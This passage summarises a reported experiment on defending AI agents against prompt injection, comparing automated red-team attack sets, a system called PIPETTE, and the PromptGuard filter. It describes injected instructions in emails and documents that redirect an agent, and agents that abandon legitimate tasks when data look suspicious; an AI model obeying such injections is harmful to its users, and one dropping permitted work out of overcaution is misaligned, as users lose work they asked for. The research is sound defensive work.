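Training on more attacks does not necessarily make an agent more robust. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on injections from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. Under the worst of three new attacks, the model trained on the larger set failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the one trained on the smaller set failed on 11. The sample is small, but the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four comparisons.

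According to the researchers, the tools mostly reworded a few techniques, so thousands of examples taught the model to resist only those few. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, because agents trained in the usual way can learn to abandon a task whenever the data look suspicious. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86% before.

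A separate filter can block attacks but also prevent the assistant from completing the user's tasks. Help Net Security reports that, under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its tasks. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the whole email or document, including the information that the agent needs.
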